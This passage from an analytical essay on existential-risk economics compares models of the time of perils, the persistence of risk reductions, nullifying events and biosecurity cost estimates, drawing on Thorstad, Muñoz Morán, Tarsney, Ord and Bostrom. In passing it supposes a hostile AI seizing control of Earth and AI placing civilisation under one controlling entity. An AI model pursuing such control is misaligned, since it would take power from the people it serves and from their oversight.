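| Two dangerous periods | 0.00146 | 0.15 | 29 | 8,820 | 1,400 |

In the top left-hand cell, the action is worth 53 minutes. If the risk falls after a century, the action is worth about fifteen and a half hours when value stays constant and 10,900 years when value grows with the cube of time. In the last case, the baseline is about 49 billion years of the present world, and the action is worth 2.2 ten-millionths of that.

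Except in the logistic column, falling risk and growing value each increase the gain far less alone than together. Alone, falling risk multiplies the gain by 18 and cubic growth multiplies it by 670. Together they multiply it by 109 million, far more than the product of the two factors, which is about 12,000. This is because cubic growth takes tens of thousands of years to add much value, and humanity is likely to survive that long only if the risk falls.

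The extra value lies far in the future. In the cubic case, the average unit of value in the baseline arrives about 40,000 years from now, when a single year is worth some 64 million present years. The result therefore depends heavily on the later risk. Dividing that risk by ten would multiply the baseline by about ten if value were constant, by a hundred under linear growth and by ten thousand under cubic growth. In the cubic case, lowering the later risk from 0.01% to 0.001% a year would raise the gain from 10,900 years to more than 100 million. The risk in the first year and the effectiveness of the action are the same in all these cases.

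Logistic growth yields more expected value than cubic growth when extinction risk is constant, but less when the risk falls. Most of the logistic increase comes within five centuries, and under constant risk civilisation may not last much longer than that. Cubic growth starts slowly but has no ceiling, so it overtakes logistic growth if civilisation lasts long enough.

Some of the summary figures in the report do not match this table. In the text, the gain under cubic growth is 11 million times the gain under constant value if there is a time of perils, but in the table it is 6.2 million times. The text also gives two billion years as the top of the range for risk reductions of one ten-thousandth that last up to fifty years. The largest such entry in the table is 546,000, which still leaves a vast range. The two billion may have come from a much more drastic case in the notebook, where an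 action that removes half of the risk for fifty years is worth 2.8 billion.

The inputs are guesses. A reply in the comment thread *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* concedes that the report's settings are not backed by enough data and that risk is unlikely to stay constant through long eras. The ratios between cells are therefore more informative than any single cell, because they show which assumptions affect the result most.

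### Several dangerous periods, and a slow decline

A civilisation that survives its first time of perils may face another. Muñoz Morán generalises the model with what he calls the Great Filters Hypothesis, borrowing a term from the economist Robin Hanson. Under this hypothesis, humanity will face one or more periods of unusually high risk, and the risk will otherwise be low. The time of perils is the special case with exactly one such period. Rethink Priorities describes the general hypothesis as more plausible for that reason, and it must be at least as probable, because it is true whenever the narrower one is. But we can infer less from it about the gain, which depends on how many filters there are.

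In the third row of the table, a second dangerous century follows five hundred safe years. It lowers the gain by 18% to 19%, not by about 25% as the report says. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving a dangerous century and a 99% chance of surviving a safe one, so replacing a safe century with a dangerous one multiplies the expected value of everything afterwards by 0.8/0.99, or 0.81. One extra dangerous century makes little difference, but the losses compound, and ten would leave about 12% of the gain. A civilisation that faced one every few centuries forever would be in something like the Simple Model, with a somewhat lower average risk.

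By contrast, an action that helps with both filters can be worth more than it would be if there were only one. Muñoz Morán suggests that improving institutional decision-making might be such an action. When value is constant and the reduction lasts for two thousand years, long enough to cover both dangerous centuries, the gain is 0.38 years with two filters and 0.31 with one.

Risk might also decline gradually. In Muñoz Morán's model of this, the risk starts at 0.2229% a year and shrinks by 0.01% of itself each year, towards one in a billion. At that rate, the risk takes about 7,000 years to halve, and humanity's chance of surviving the first 30,000 years is less than one in a billion. With constant value, the gain from his one-year action is 0.000105 years, only 5% more than if the risk never fell. A decline this slow is much like a time of perils lasting fifty centuries.

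With growing value, though, his figures for gradual decline are unreliable because, as he warns, they depend on how many years the computer adds up. The table entries stop after 10,000 years, which gives a gain of 0.11 years under cubic growth. But about one civilisation in five billion survives to the era of negligible risk, and in the model it then has an expected billion further years of cubic growth. In the notebook's output, the single year 50 million years from now adds the value of 24 million present years to the baseline. Continuing the sum to the end would raise the gain to hundreds of trillions of years. The gain is only 0.11 years because the sum stops early, and the larger figure depends entirely on the one-in-five-billion chance of survival.

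### Whether the danger is temporary

The large gains mostly depend on a steep fall in risk within a few centuries. Thorstad thinks pessimists will find it especially hard to explain why risk should fall. They believe the present risk is high because new technologies have given people unprecedented power to destroy. Future technologies will presumably be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. A pessimist has to show that humanity's ability to manage this power will soon catch up with it.

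Sagan and Ord expect it to catch up because humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to develop prudence, patience and self-discipline, and argues that a civilisation can develop these virtues even if its individual members do not improve. Bostrom, more cautiously, says an optimist could expect prejudice to decline and people to become more used to thinking about global risks.

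Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how gains like these would make the risk many times smaller. He considers two of Ord's virtues. A united humanity would care about everyone's safety, whereas a single country cares mainly about its own people. But India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's population. Even for a country with only 5%, uniting the world would multiply the number of people its decision-makers answer for by at most twenty, and he says the pessimist needs a change orders of magnitude greater. As for patience, governments can appoint commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, and some have, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

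The argument about patience is persuasive for present institutions, but the one about unity is weaker than it seems. The factor of twenty measures how much more a decision-maker would care about preventing a catastrophe, and the risk could fall by a larger factor than that. For example, a government that cared twenty times as much might ban a dangerous technology it would otherwise have tolerated, and so remove that danger almost completely. This shows only that a large fall is possible, and Sagan and Ord have not shown that it is likely or that it would last.

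An argument from economics is more precise. Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, models an economy that can put its workers and its research into either consumption or safety. As Thorstad sets out the model, the risk δ at a given time is

δ = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and k, ε and β are positive constants. More consumption raises the risk and more safety lowers it. As people become richer, an extra unit of consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. The best policy therefore moves resources into safety. If this happens quickly enough, and consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety lowers it, the risk first rises and then falls exponentially towards zero. Economists call such an inverted U a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution. On this account we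 are living in a time of perils because we are rich enough to build dangerous things but not yet rich enough to pay for protection from them.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he raises three doubts. The model treats consumption as the source of risk, whereas pessimists mostly fear technologies such as engineered pathogens and AI. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation would be a substantial change, because technology is an input to both sectors, and results proved for an economy's outputs may not hold for its inputs.

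His next doubt is that spending on safety may not reduce the risk. No amount of labour can stop a large asteroid with present technology, and Ord and others advise against developing the ability to deflect one, because people could also use it to steer asteroids towards the Earth.

Finally, the model describes the best possible allocation of resources. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has an incentive to let others pay for it. Pessimists themselves complain that the world spends far too little on it.

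A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's argument, thinks the model's result comes from assuming that safety research lowers risk exponentially and quickly, though he had not checked this formally. If he is right, the steep decline in risk comes largely from an assumption about how well safety research works, and the economics explains why a rich society would pay for that research.

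The later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024), partly answers this. It treats technology itself as the source of danger, as Thorstad's pessimists do, and observes that faster development shortens the time humanity spends at each level of technology. It adds that the best policy "can yield" a Kuznets curve, in which case faster growth also brings the safe period forward. The revised version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) criticises earlier work for assuming that a society that stopped developing would be perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, such a society would still face its risk every year, so the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

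This answers the objection that the original model attributed risk to the wrong cause. It does not answer the objection about real governments, because the Kuznets curve still comes from what a planner would choose. The paper's conclusion also falls short of what a time of perils requires, since the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk could still leave that risk high. For a 10% reduction to yield Thorstad's 16 centuries, risk must fall two-hundredfold after two centuries, and showing that growth tends to help does not establish a fall that large.

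The remaining argument is that people will settle other worlds, so that no single disaster can kill everyone. Sagan held this view, the astronomer Milan Ćirković has defended it at length, and Musk gives it as a main reason for going to Mars. Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, because they are very unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at one in six and natural risk at only one in ten thousand, so eliminating natural risk would barely change the total.

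The dangers that pessimists fear most could reach other planets. Whoever released a pathogen capable of killing everyone on Earth might well get it to Mars, and a few Martian colonists would be unlikely to stop a hostile AI that controlled the Earth. Settlements around other stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light and they might have years of warning, but we are millennia from building them. If the risk stays at 20% a century for the twenty centuries until then, the 10% reduction is worth 0.4v even if the later risk is only 0.1% a century. Some writers think that settlement would add to the danger by giving people new reasons and means to fight.

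Thorstad leaves aside one further argument, that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage every other risk. Bostrom has discussed this possibility, but Thorstad says it raises too many questions for a single paper. Pessimists who expect this outcome can accept all of Thorstad's replies on wisdom, economics and space and still believe that the period of danger will be short.

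Thorstad (2022) called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, but in the later published paper he says only that the arguments he examines for it are inconclusive. His objections support the milder verdict, because they show only that nobody has given a good reason to expect the risk to fall quickly and permanently to a fraction of one per cent. Evidence is also needed to forecast that the risk will stay at 20% a century, which would give humanity about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the next five thousand years, and his objections do not provide it.

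## How much the duration of the reduction matters

Most of the reductions considered so far last for one year or one century. Keeping the risk lower for longer would do more good, though not always in proportion to the extra time. Writers use "persistence" to mean both how long the reduction lasts and how long its effects last, which can differ enormously.

### Two meanings of persistence

Muñoz Morán defines persistence (P) as the number of years an action keeps the risk lower. His law on computing power has a persistence of five years, and a space shield against asteroids might have a persistence of thousands. Tarsney instead uses the word for how long a state of the world lasts after someone brings it about. If that state is humanity's survival, it persists until humanity dies out.

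A very short reduction can have a very long effect. Suppose that a law stops a laboratory from releasing a deadly pathogen in 2030, and that parliament repeals the law in 2031. The people it saved do not die when the law lapses, and their descendants may live for as long as humanity lasts. This is how five years of lower risk could add 28.6 years to the expected value of the future in the earlier example. (Grilo denies that the effect lasts, and expects it to decay.)

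An effect can last a long time without being valuable. Tarsney points out that anybody can bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years, but this change to the world is unimportant.

### Reductions of up to two thousand years

Muñoz Morán calculates the gain from removing one ten-thousandth of the risk in each year for five different lengths of time. If a year of human life keeps the value it has now, the gains in years of the present world are:

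| Persistence (P) | Constant risk | Time of perils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0001 (53 minutes) | 0.00177 (15.5 hours) |
| 5 years | 0.0005 (4.4 hours) | 0.00887 (3.2 days) |
| 50 years | 0.00474 (1.7 days) | 0.0884 (32 days) |
| 500 years | 0.0302 (11 days) | 0.207 (76 days) |
| 2,000 years | 0.0443 (16 days) | 0.312 (114 days) |

The value of a reduction rises almost in proportion to its duration up to 50 years. A 50-year reduction is worth 47 times as much as a one-year reduction under constant risk and 50 times as much in the time of perils. Beyond 50 years, the value rises more slowly than the duration. A 2,000-year reduction lasts 40 times as long as a 50-year one but is only about nine times as valuable under constant risk and three and a half times as valuable in the time of perils.

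The two columns flatten for different reasons. Under constant risk every year is like the first, so lowering the risk in any year is worth f × v to the people alive at the start of it. Seen from today, we have to multiply that by the chance that humanity gets there. When f is small, a reduction lasting P years is therefore worth approximately

G = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^P]/r

where r is the yearly risk and v the value of a year. Humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the first hundred years, so covering the 101st year is worth 80% as much as covering the first. The figure falls to half after about 310 years and to about 1% after 2,000. A reduction that lasted for ever would be worth 0.0449 years, barely more than one that lasted for 2,000.

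In the time of perils, the gain from a longer reduction flattens because the danger passes. Each year of reduction during the dangerous century adds about 15 hours to the gain, but a year just afterwards adds only about 40 minutes, since the risk is 22 times lower. With the same risks, a reduction that lasted exactly the dangerous century would be worth about 0.18 years, which is more than four-fifths of the gain from a 500-year reduction and more than half of the gain from a 2,000-year one.

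It would still be less than a fifth of the roughly 0.98 years gained from a permanent reduction. Each later year of reduced risk adds little, but humanity can expect to live through about ten thousand of them if it survives the first century. A reduction that lasts just through the dangerous period captures most of the benefit only if the realistic alternative is one that lasts a few centuries longer.

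Muñoz Morán concludes that, in general, adding a year to a one-year reduction is much more valuable than adding a year to a hundred-year reduction. This is right for the time of perils but exaggerated under constant risk, where the later year is still worth four-fifths as much as the earlier one.

If value grows, the benefit of extending the reduction levels off later. With constant risk and cubic growth, a 500-year reduction is worth 494 times as much as a one-year reduction, compared with 302 times when value is constant. Under cubic growth, most of the value lies beyond the first 500 years, so lowering the risk in year 400 protects nearly as much of it as lowering the risk in year one.

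The forum version of the report, published by Rethink Priorities, says that "great value requires relatively high persistence", which could be implausible. This fits poorly with the report's numbers. If risk and value stay constant, even 2,000 years of lower risk are worth only 16 days. If there is a time of perils and value grows with the cube of time, a single year of lower risk is worth 10,900 years. In these calculations, going from one year to 2,000 multiplies the gain by at most about 1,500, while changing the assumptions about the later future multiplies it by up to about a hundred million.

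### Permanent reductions

Both columns of the table assume that the action removes a tiny fraction of the risk. *High risk, low reward* considers much more powerful actions under the Simple Model. If an action removes all risk for N centuries, humanity gets N safe centuries followed by the future it would have had anyway, so the gain is N × v. The returns do not diminish, because humanity is certain to reach every century that the action protects. But a gain of 1,000 × v would require removing all risk for 1,000 centuries.

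Thorstad also considers an action that removes a fraction f of the risk in every century, for ever. The baseline on the Simple Model is v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r − v. Replacing r with (1 − f)r raises it to v/[(1 − f)r] − v, and subtracting the old value from the new one leaves

G = [f/(1 − f)] × v/r

If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, a permanent 10% cut, to 18%, is worth five-ninths of a century. This is less than six times the value of the same cut for one century, because a risk of 18% still leaves humanity with little time to benefit. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and raises the expected value of the future from 4v to 49v. This gain is worth 45 centuries, which is fifty times the value of a 90% cut for one century and more than eleven times the original expected value.

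The gain has no upper limit. A permanent 99% cut would be worth 495 centuries, and removing all risk for ever would have infinite value, though Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it. He considers even 45 centuries too little to support the astronomical value thesis, given how optimistic it is to assume that anybody could cut the risk by 90% in every future century. The gain is also inversely proportional to the starting risk, r. The same 90% cut would be worth 450 centuries if the risk started at 2%, so pessimism about the risk again makes reducing it less valuable.

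His main doubt is whether such actions exist. He grants that international institutions founded today might last several centuries, but he finds it hard to believe that they or their successors will be working to reduce existential risk millions of years from now.

This objection is strong against institutions that have to keep working, but weaker against an action that helps end a time of perils, because the risk might then stay low without anyone maintaining the original measure. Permanently lowering the risk from 20% to 0.1% a century, a cut of 99.5%, is worth 995 centuries under the formula. However, nobody could credit one action with all of that gain if humanity was likely to reach safety anyway.

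### Repeal, and actions that others would have taken

Muñoz Morán conjectures that reductions in risk are unlikely to last more than 50 years. He argues that some actions might lower the risk a lot or for a long time, but that actions that do both are rare. He presents this as an empirical hypothesis, without data, and says that persistence probably deserves its own report.

The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It gives a reason to doubt that drastic reductions in risk last, but no reason to doubt that slight ones do. His own example, an asteroid shield, would work for thousands of years but reduce risk only slightly. On Ord's estimates of natural and total existential risk, it could remove at most 0.06% of this century's total.

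He gives two further reasons to doubt long persistence. Political or technological change may weaken a measure's effect, and given enough time somebody else will probably do something similar. Repeal shortens the reduction itself, while the prospect of somebody else acting lowers the value of acting first, even if the original law stays in force forever.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, separate these considerations. They split the value that an event adds into three factors:

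value added = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is the value that a state of affairs adds per unit of time, and persistence is how long the state lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which the state would not have existed without the event that caused it. If a reform lasts a hundred years but would have come about thirty years later without its campaigners, its contingency is 30%.

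Contingency can be hard to work out for a temporary reduction in risk. Muñoz Morán imagines an action in year 1 that lowers the risk for ten years, when somebody else would have taken the same action in year 5. He leaves open how much credit the first action deserves. The answer depends on what the other person's action would have done and on what that person does now:

- If the other measure would also have expired at the end of year 10, the first action adds four years of lower risk, and its contingency is 40%.
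- If the other measure would have lasted for ten years of its own, and the other person now does nothing, the first action adds cover in years 1 to 4 but loses it in years 11 to 14. Under a constant risk of 0.2229% a year, the net gain is less than 1% of what ten years of cover seemed to be worth.
- If the other person waits and acts when the first measure expires, humanity gets twenty years of cover instead of ten, and the first action deserves full credit for ten of them.

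The framework gives a different answer when we apply it to humanity's survival instead of to the law. If the law prevented an extinction in year 3, a similar law in year 5 would have come too late, so humanity's whole later existence is contingent on the first law. MacAskill and colleagues present their framework as a useful heuristic and accept that other methods will sometimes be better. For reductions in risk, it is safer to write down the risk in every year with and without the action and compare the two futures directly. This counts the years of overlap correctly and includes the lasting benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

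### Events that cancel the effect

Surviving this century may not make a permanent difference, because humanity might die out in a later one, or another civilisation might have taken its place if it had died out. Tarsney builds both possibilities into a model that compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One is a public health programme in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year of life in full health). The other is work on existential risk, such as research on pandemics, which adds a small amount p to the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now.

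The model leaves out any benefit of the second option during those thousand years. It also has no separate term for the duration of the reduction. Lowering the risk for one year and lowering it for five hundred count equally if both make humanity equally likely to survive the thousand years.

From then on, either of two kinds of event can cancel the effect. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the action saved. Alternatively, in the world where humanity died out, a new intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. After either event, what exists no longer depends on whether humanity survived the first thousand years. Tarsney calls them "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant combined rate, written here as q to distinguish it from the extinction risk r. The expected value of the work on existential risk is

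p × ∫ [E + w × n(t)] × e^(−qt) dt

where t is the number of years after the first thousand, E is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, w is the yearly value of each settled star system, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by then. The factor e^(−qt) is the chance that nothing has yet cancelled the effect, and it works like a discount rate. If cancelling events happen once in 10,000 years on average, the effect has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100,000.

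Tarsney chooses most of the other numbers to disfavour work on the far future. To estimate p, he supposes that all of humanity's labour over a thousand years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He assumes that Earth provides six billion quality-adjusted life years a year, roughly as it does now. He also assumes that settlement of the galaxy begins in 3022 and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, with an average of 300 million people at each star. He works out an Earth-bound version of the model too, in which nobody settles other stars and civilisation can last at most 500 million years.

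The results below give the value of the work on existential risk as a multiple of the value of the public health programme:

| Cancelling events per year (q) | With space settlement | Earth-bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,200 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If civilisation settles space, the work on existential risk is the better option when q, the annual chance of a cancelling event, is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. Across much of the range, dividing q by ten multiplies the value of the work by about ten thousand, because the effect lasts ten times as long and settlement, which grows with the cube of time, has by then made civilisation about a thousand times as large.

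An Earth-bound civilisation gains only extra time, so its value rises in proportion to 1/q, just as the value of an absolute reduction rises in proportion to 1/r on the Simple Model. The threshold is about 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event in 83 million years, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. The annual chance that another intelligent species will evolve on Earth may exceed this, and if so, humanity would fail to meet the threshold even if it faced no risk at all.

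He thinks q could plausibly lie anywhere from just under 1% a year to a rate so low that it hardly matters. Muñoz Morán's two levels of extinction risk fall on either side of the threshold for a civilisation that settles space. If the risk stayed indefinitely at his present level of 0.2229% a year, the work on existential risk would be worth less than a thousandth as much as the health programme. At his later level of 0.01% a year, it would be worth about three times as much as the programme.

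The thresholds also depend heavily on p. Tarsney shows that if a million dollars bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in the chance of survival, and the Earth-bound civilisation were a hundred times as valuable as the present one, the threshold would rise from 0.000000012 to 0.006 a year. He also cites an estimate by Todd that implies a p of at least one in ten million. With that p, the threshold would be about 0.06 a year, well above any rate he considers plausible, even if the Earth-bound civilisation were no more valuable than ours. So doubts about persistence give reason to reject the Earth-bound case only when combined with a very low estimate of p. Tarsney warns against taking any of these estimates of p too seriously.

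The rate of cancelling events depends on what people are trying to change. Later governments can undo a political reform, and if the reform fails today, somebody may achieve it in fifty years. Extinction is much harder to reverse, and a civilisation that survives the next thousand years may be hard to destroy. Tarsney therefore suggests that preventing existential catastrophes may have a higher expected value than trying to reform institutions or change people's values.

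## Whether lowering risk now makes a very long future more likely

The best-known calculation in this debate does not mention how long a reduction in risk lasts. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimates that a technologically mature civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length, lived by simulated human minds. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, and supposes that somebody lowers existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. The expected gain is

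10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

Bostrom gives a smaller number on page 19 of his article, where he writes that the reduction is "worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives. A reader quoted the passage in the forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and the replies confirmed that the correct figure is 10^30. Grilo found the same error. Correcting it makes the gain ten billion times larger, although anyone who accepts the multiplication would already find 10^20 lives overwhelming.

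Multiplying a reduction in extinction risk by the value of a vast future assumes that the chance of that future rises by the same amount. Thorstad and Grilo both reject this assumption. Thorstad argues that humanity would still have to survive every later century, and Grilo argues that averting an early extinction may mostly lead to futures that are only slightly longer.

### Risk in one century and risk over ten million

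Thorstad's working paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), later published in *Ethics*, examines a more cautious example from Bostrom's article, in which a population of one billion lives on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom says that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, is worth at least 100 million of these lives.

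That is correct if the 10^−8 is a fall in cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any time during the billion years. It does not follow from an equal fall in this century's risk, because 9,999,999 dangerous centuries would remain. If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. For ten million centuries, this gives:

| Risk per century (r) | Chance of lasting a billion years |
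|---|---|
| 20% | 10^−969,100 |
| 1% | 10^−43,648 |
| 0.01% | 10^−434 |
| 1.84 in a million | 10^−8 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% |

An action that raises humanity's chance of surviving a billion years by 10^−8 must leave that chance at 10^−8 or more. If extinction risk is the same in every century, it can then be at most 1.84 in a million per century. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million, but his equation gives 1.84.) Many of the writers he criticises put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so the risk would have to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay there. Thorstad considers this an enormous change that Bostrom's wording makes look tiny.

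People alive now have little control over risk in the distant future. If the present generation runs a 10% risk of extinction, the next hundred thousand generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million per generation. Each of them would have to make sacrifices that mostly benefited people not yet born, and none could punish its successors for being careless.

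In the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord praised this part of the paper. He has proposed a constitution for humanity that would commit each generation to a shrinking share of a finite "risk budget". If the risk were 1% this century and halved every century after that, the risks would add up to 2%, and humanity would have at least a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. Ord agrees that keeping to such a budget would not be easy.

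### A small chance of lasting safety

Ord rejects the rest of the objection. There only has to be some chance that later centuries will be safe regardless of the action Bostrom evaluates. Ord finds it very plausible that this chance is at least one in a million, and his own best guess is much higher.

Suppose the chance of lasting safety is one in a million, and that otherwise humanity dies out fairly soon. Lowering this century's extinction risk by 10^−8 then adds 100 expected lives from the billion-year future, compared with Bostrom's 100 million. Matching his figure would require lowering this century's risk by a full percentage point. If the chance of lasting safety were 10%, the 10^−8 reduction would add ten million expected lives.

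When Bostrom's multiplication is applied to this century's risk, it must also include the probability that humanity will last a billion years if it survives the century. Thorstad is right that this probability matters, but it could be a tenth or a millionth. It is as small as 10^−969,100 only for someone certain that a 20% risk per century will continue forever.

In this example, cutting this century's extinction risk by one percentage point saves, in expectation, about 80 million of the eight billion people alive now. If the chance of lasting safety is one in a million, the billion-year future adds another 100 million expected lives, which slightly more than doubles the case for the action. If the chance were one in a billion, the far future would add only 100,000 expected lives, and the case would rest almost entirely on the interests of present people.

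Readers made similar points when Eevee and Thorstad posted *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, a blog version of the argument, on the forum in 2023. Dan Keys imagined that humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of surviving for a billion. People today could then raise its overall chance by 10^−8 just by raising the 1% to 1.01%, without changing the later risk.

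Joe Benton suggested a "time of perils" model, in which ten dangerous centuries are followed by a long safe era. If the risk is 20% in each dangerous century and the safe era contains Bostrom's 10^16 lives, removing one hundred-millionth of this century's risk adds about 2.7 million expected lives. Benton also divided his result by 20 to allow for doubt about the model, which would reduce this figure to about 134,000.

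Thorstad answered that a constant risk can serve as a rough average when risk varies little from century to century, but he warned that averaging overvalues the future if most of the danger comes early. For example, if the risk of extinction is 20% per century for fifty centuries and zero afterwards, it averages one in a million per century over ten million centuries. Humanity's expected survival would be about 147 centuries, compared with about a million if the risk were one in a million every century. The warning is sound, but it is a reason to model the dangerous period separately, as Keys and Benton do.

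The probability of lasting safety is harder to justify. Thorstad complains that people in this debate are quick to assign probabilities to models, and calls such assignments "statements in need of argument". Ord offers the nautilus as a biological precedent. Its family has survived for about 500 million years, so yearly extinction risks close to one in a billion do occur. This is weak evidence about humanity, because the nautilus is an exceptional survivor chosen with hindsight, and because humans, unlike the nautilus, have the ability to engineer a pandemic.

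In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) gives a reason to expect some dangers to pass. He borrows Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks, which last as long as people are exposed to them, and transition risks, which arise while humanity is going through some change. Nuclear war is a state risk because each additional year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of one. The arrival of artificial superintelligence may be a transition risk, since the danger may not recur if humanity survives it. There is no such danger if superintelligence is impossible.

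A constant-risk model treats both kinds alike. Rendall's example is the *Stern Review* on climate change, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which Rendall finds far too pessimistic. He thinks a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival is reasonable. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he said this was only his subjective judgement.

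*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), argues that the exact probability of reaching a state of almost no risk hardly matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity would reach it after escaping some particular danger. Together these reduce the value of averting that danger by a factor of 100, which makes little difference to a number like 10^48. He thinks the case would fail only if the probability of a future fell in proportion to its size, and he sees no reason to be confident that it does.

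One commenter replied that the original argument needed only dangerous technology and a large future population, while the new version also needs a technology that can reduce all other risks to almost nothing, which many people do not believe in. Another commenter observed that in ordinary life, the expected payoff of an offer often falls as the promised reward gets larger. These objections make it harder to treat 10% as a cautious guess, because the result is proportional to that number, but they do not prove that lasting safety has a negligible probability.

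### The biosecurity estimates

Thorstad applies his argument to an often-cited estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider spending $250 billion on biosecurity and assume that it would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe that ends humanity. They use three models to estimate N, the expected number of such catastrophes per century without the spending. If ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, 10^16 years of life are at stake, and saving one of them costs

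$250 billion/(N × 0.01 × 10^16)

Thorstad's complaint is that this ignores background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity. Let b be the risk of a biological extinction per century and r the total risk from all causes. Ten billion people live 10^12 years of life in a century. If the spending removes 1% of biological risk in every future century, the number of life-years it adds is

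10^12 × 0.01b/[r × (r − 0.01b)]

If it removes 1% of biological risk in this century only, the number is

10^12 × 0.01b/r

The table gives the resulting cost of each year of life saved:

| | N | Original estimate | Every century, r = 20% | Every century, r = 1% | This century only, r = 20% | This century only, r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $250 to $1,000 | $25 to $50 |
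| Model 2 | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $30 to $1,500 | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Model 3 | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

(Two entries differ from the paper. Its formulas give $0.50 where it prints $5.00 in the original estimate for Model 1, and $25 where it prints $13 in the last column. In both columns for r = 1%, Model 1's biological risk cannot exceed 1%, since it is part of the total.)

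Thorstad compares these figures with about $100 per year of life for the best global health programmes. All of the original estimates beat that benchmark except part of Model 2's range. If the spending reduces risk for this century only, the one estimate that still beats it is Model 1's with a total risk of 1%.

The last two columns differ from the original mainly because humanity has less time left. At a risk of 20% per century, if humanity survives this century, it can expect a future of five centuries instead of 10,000, so saving a year of life costs 2,000 times as much as in the original. At 1%, it can expect 100 centuries, and saving a year of life costs 100 times as much as in the original.

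If the total risk is 1% and the reduction is permanent, the original estimates barely change. Humanity then lasts a hundredth as long as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume, but the reduction helps in every century humanity survives, and on these numbers the two effects cancel. So background risk raises the cost only when it is well above 1% or the reduction is temporary.

Thorstad reads the original estimate as describing a reduction in extinction risk in every century. But the formula multiplies a single century's reduction by the million years, so it also fits a reduction in this century alone, if humanity can expect to last another million years once it survives this century. On that reading, the disagreement is about how long humanity can expect to last.

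Ord defends the figure of a million years as the lifespan of a typical species. He adds that a 1-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself add 1.25 million years to humanity's expected lifespan. He accepts that if risk stays high, the benefit of avoiding near-term extinction falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", but he calls that assumption the more contentious one. Another reader asked him why, and called this the heart of the disagreement.

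Ord was more interested in a criticism that Thorstad makes in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk and the length of the future separately and then multiply them, although a riskier future is likely to be shorter. For example, if the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, then the future after surviving this century is worth an expected 5 or 1,000 centuries. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century in either case. But multiplying the average risk of about 10% by the average future of about 500 centuries gives 50 centuries, which exaggerates the gain fiftyfold.

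This supports Thorstad's case more firmly than the 20% column does, because it does not assume that the risk is high. Thorstad calls all these problems "mistakes". Ord objects to the word because he thinks Thorstad is mostly proposing different empirical assumptions. Ord's objection seems fair for background risk, but multiplying two averages as if they were independent, when they are not, is closer to a real mistake.

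### Whether the people will exist

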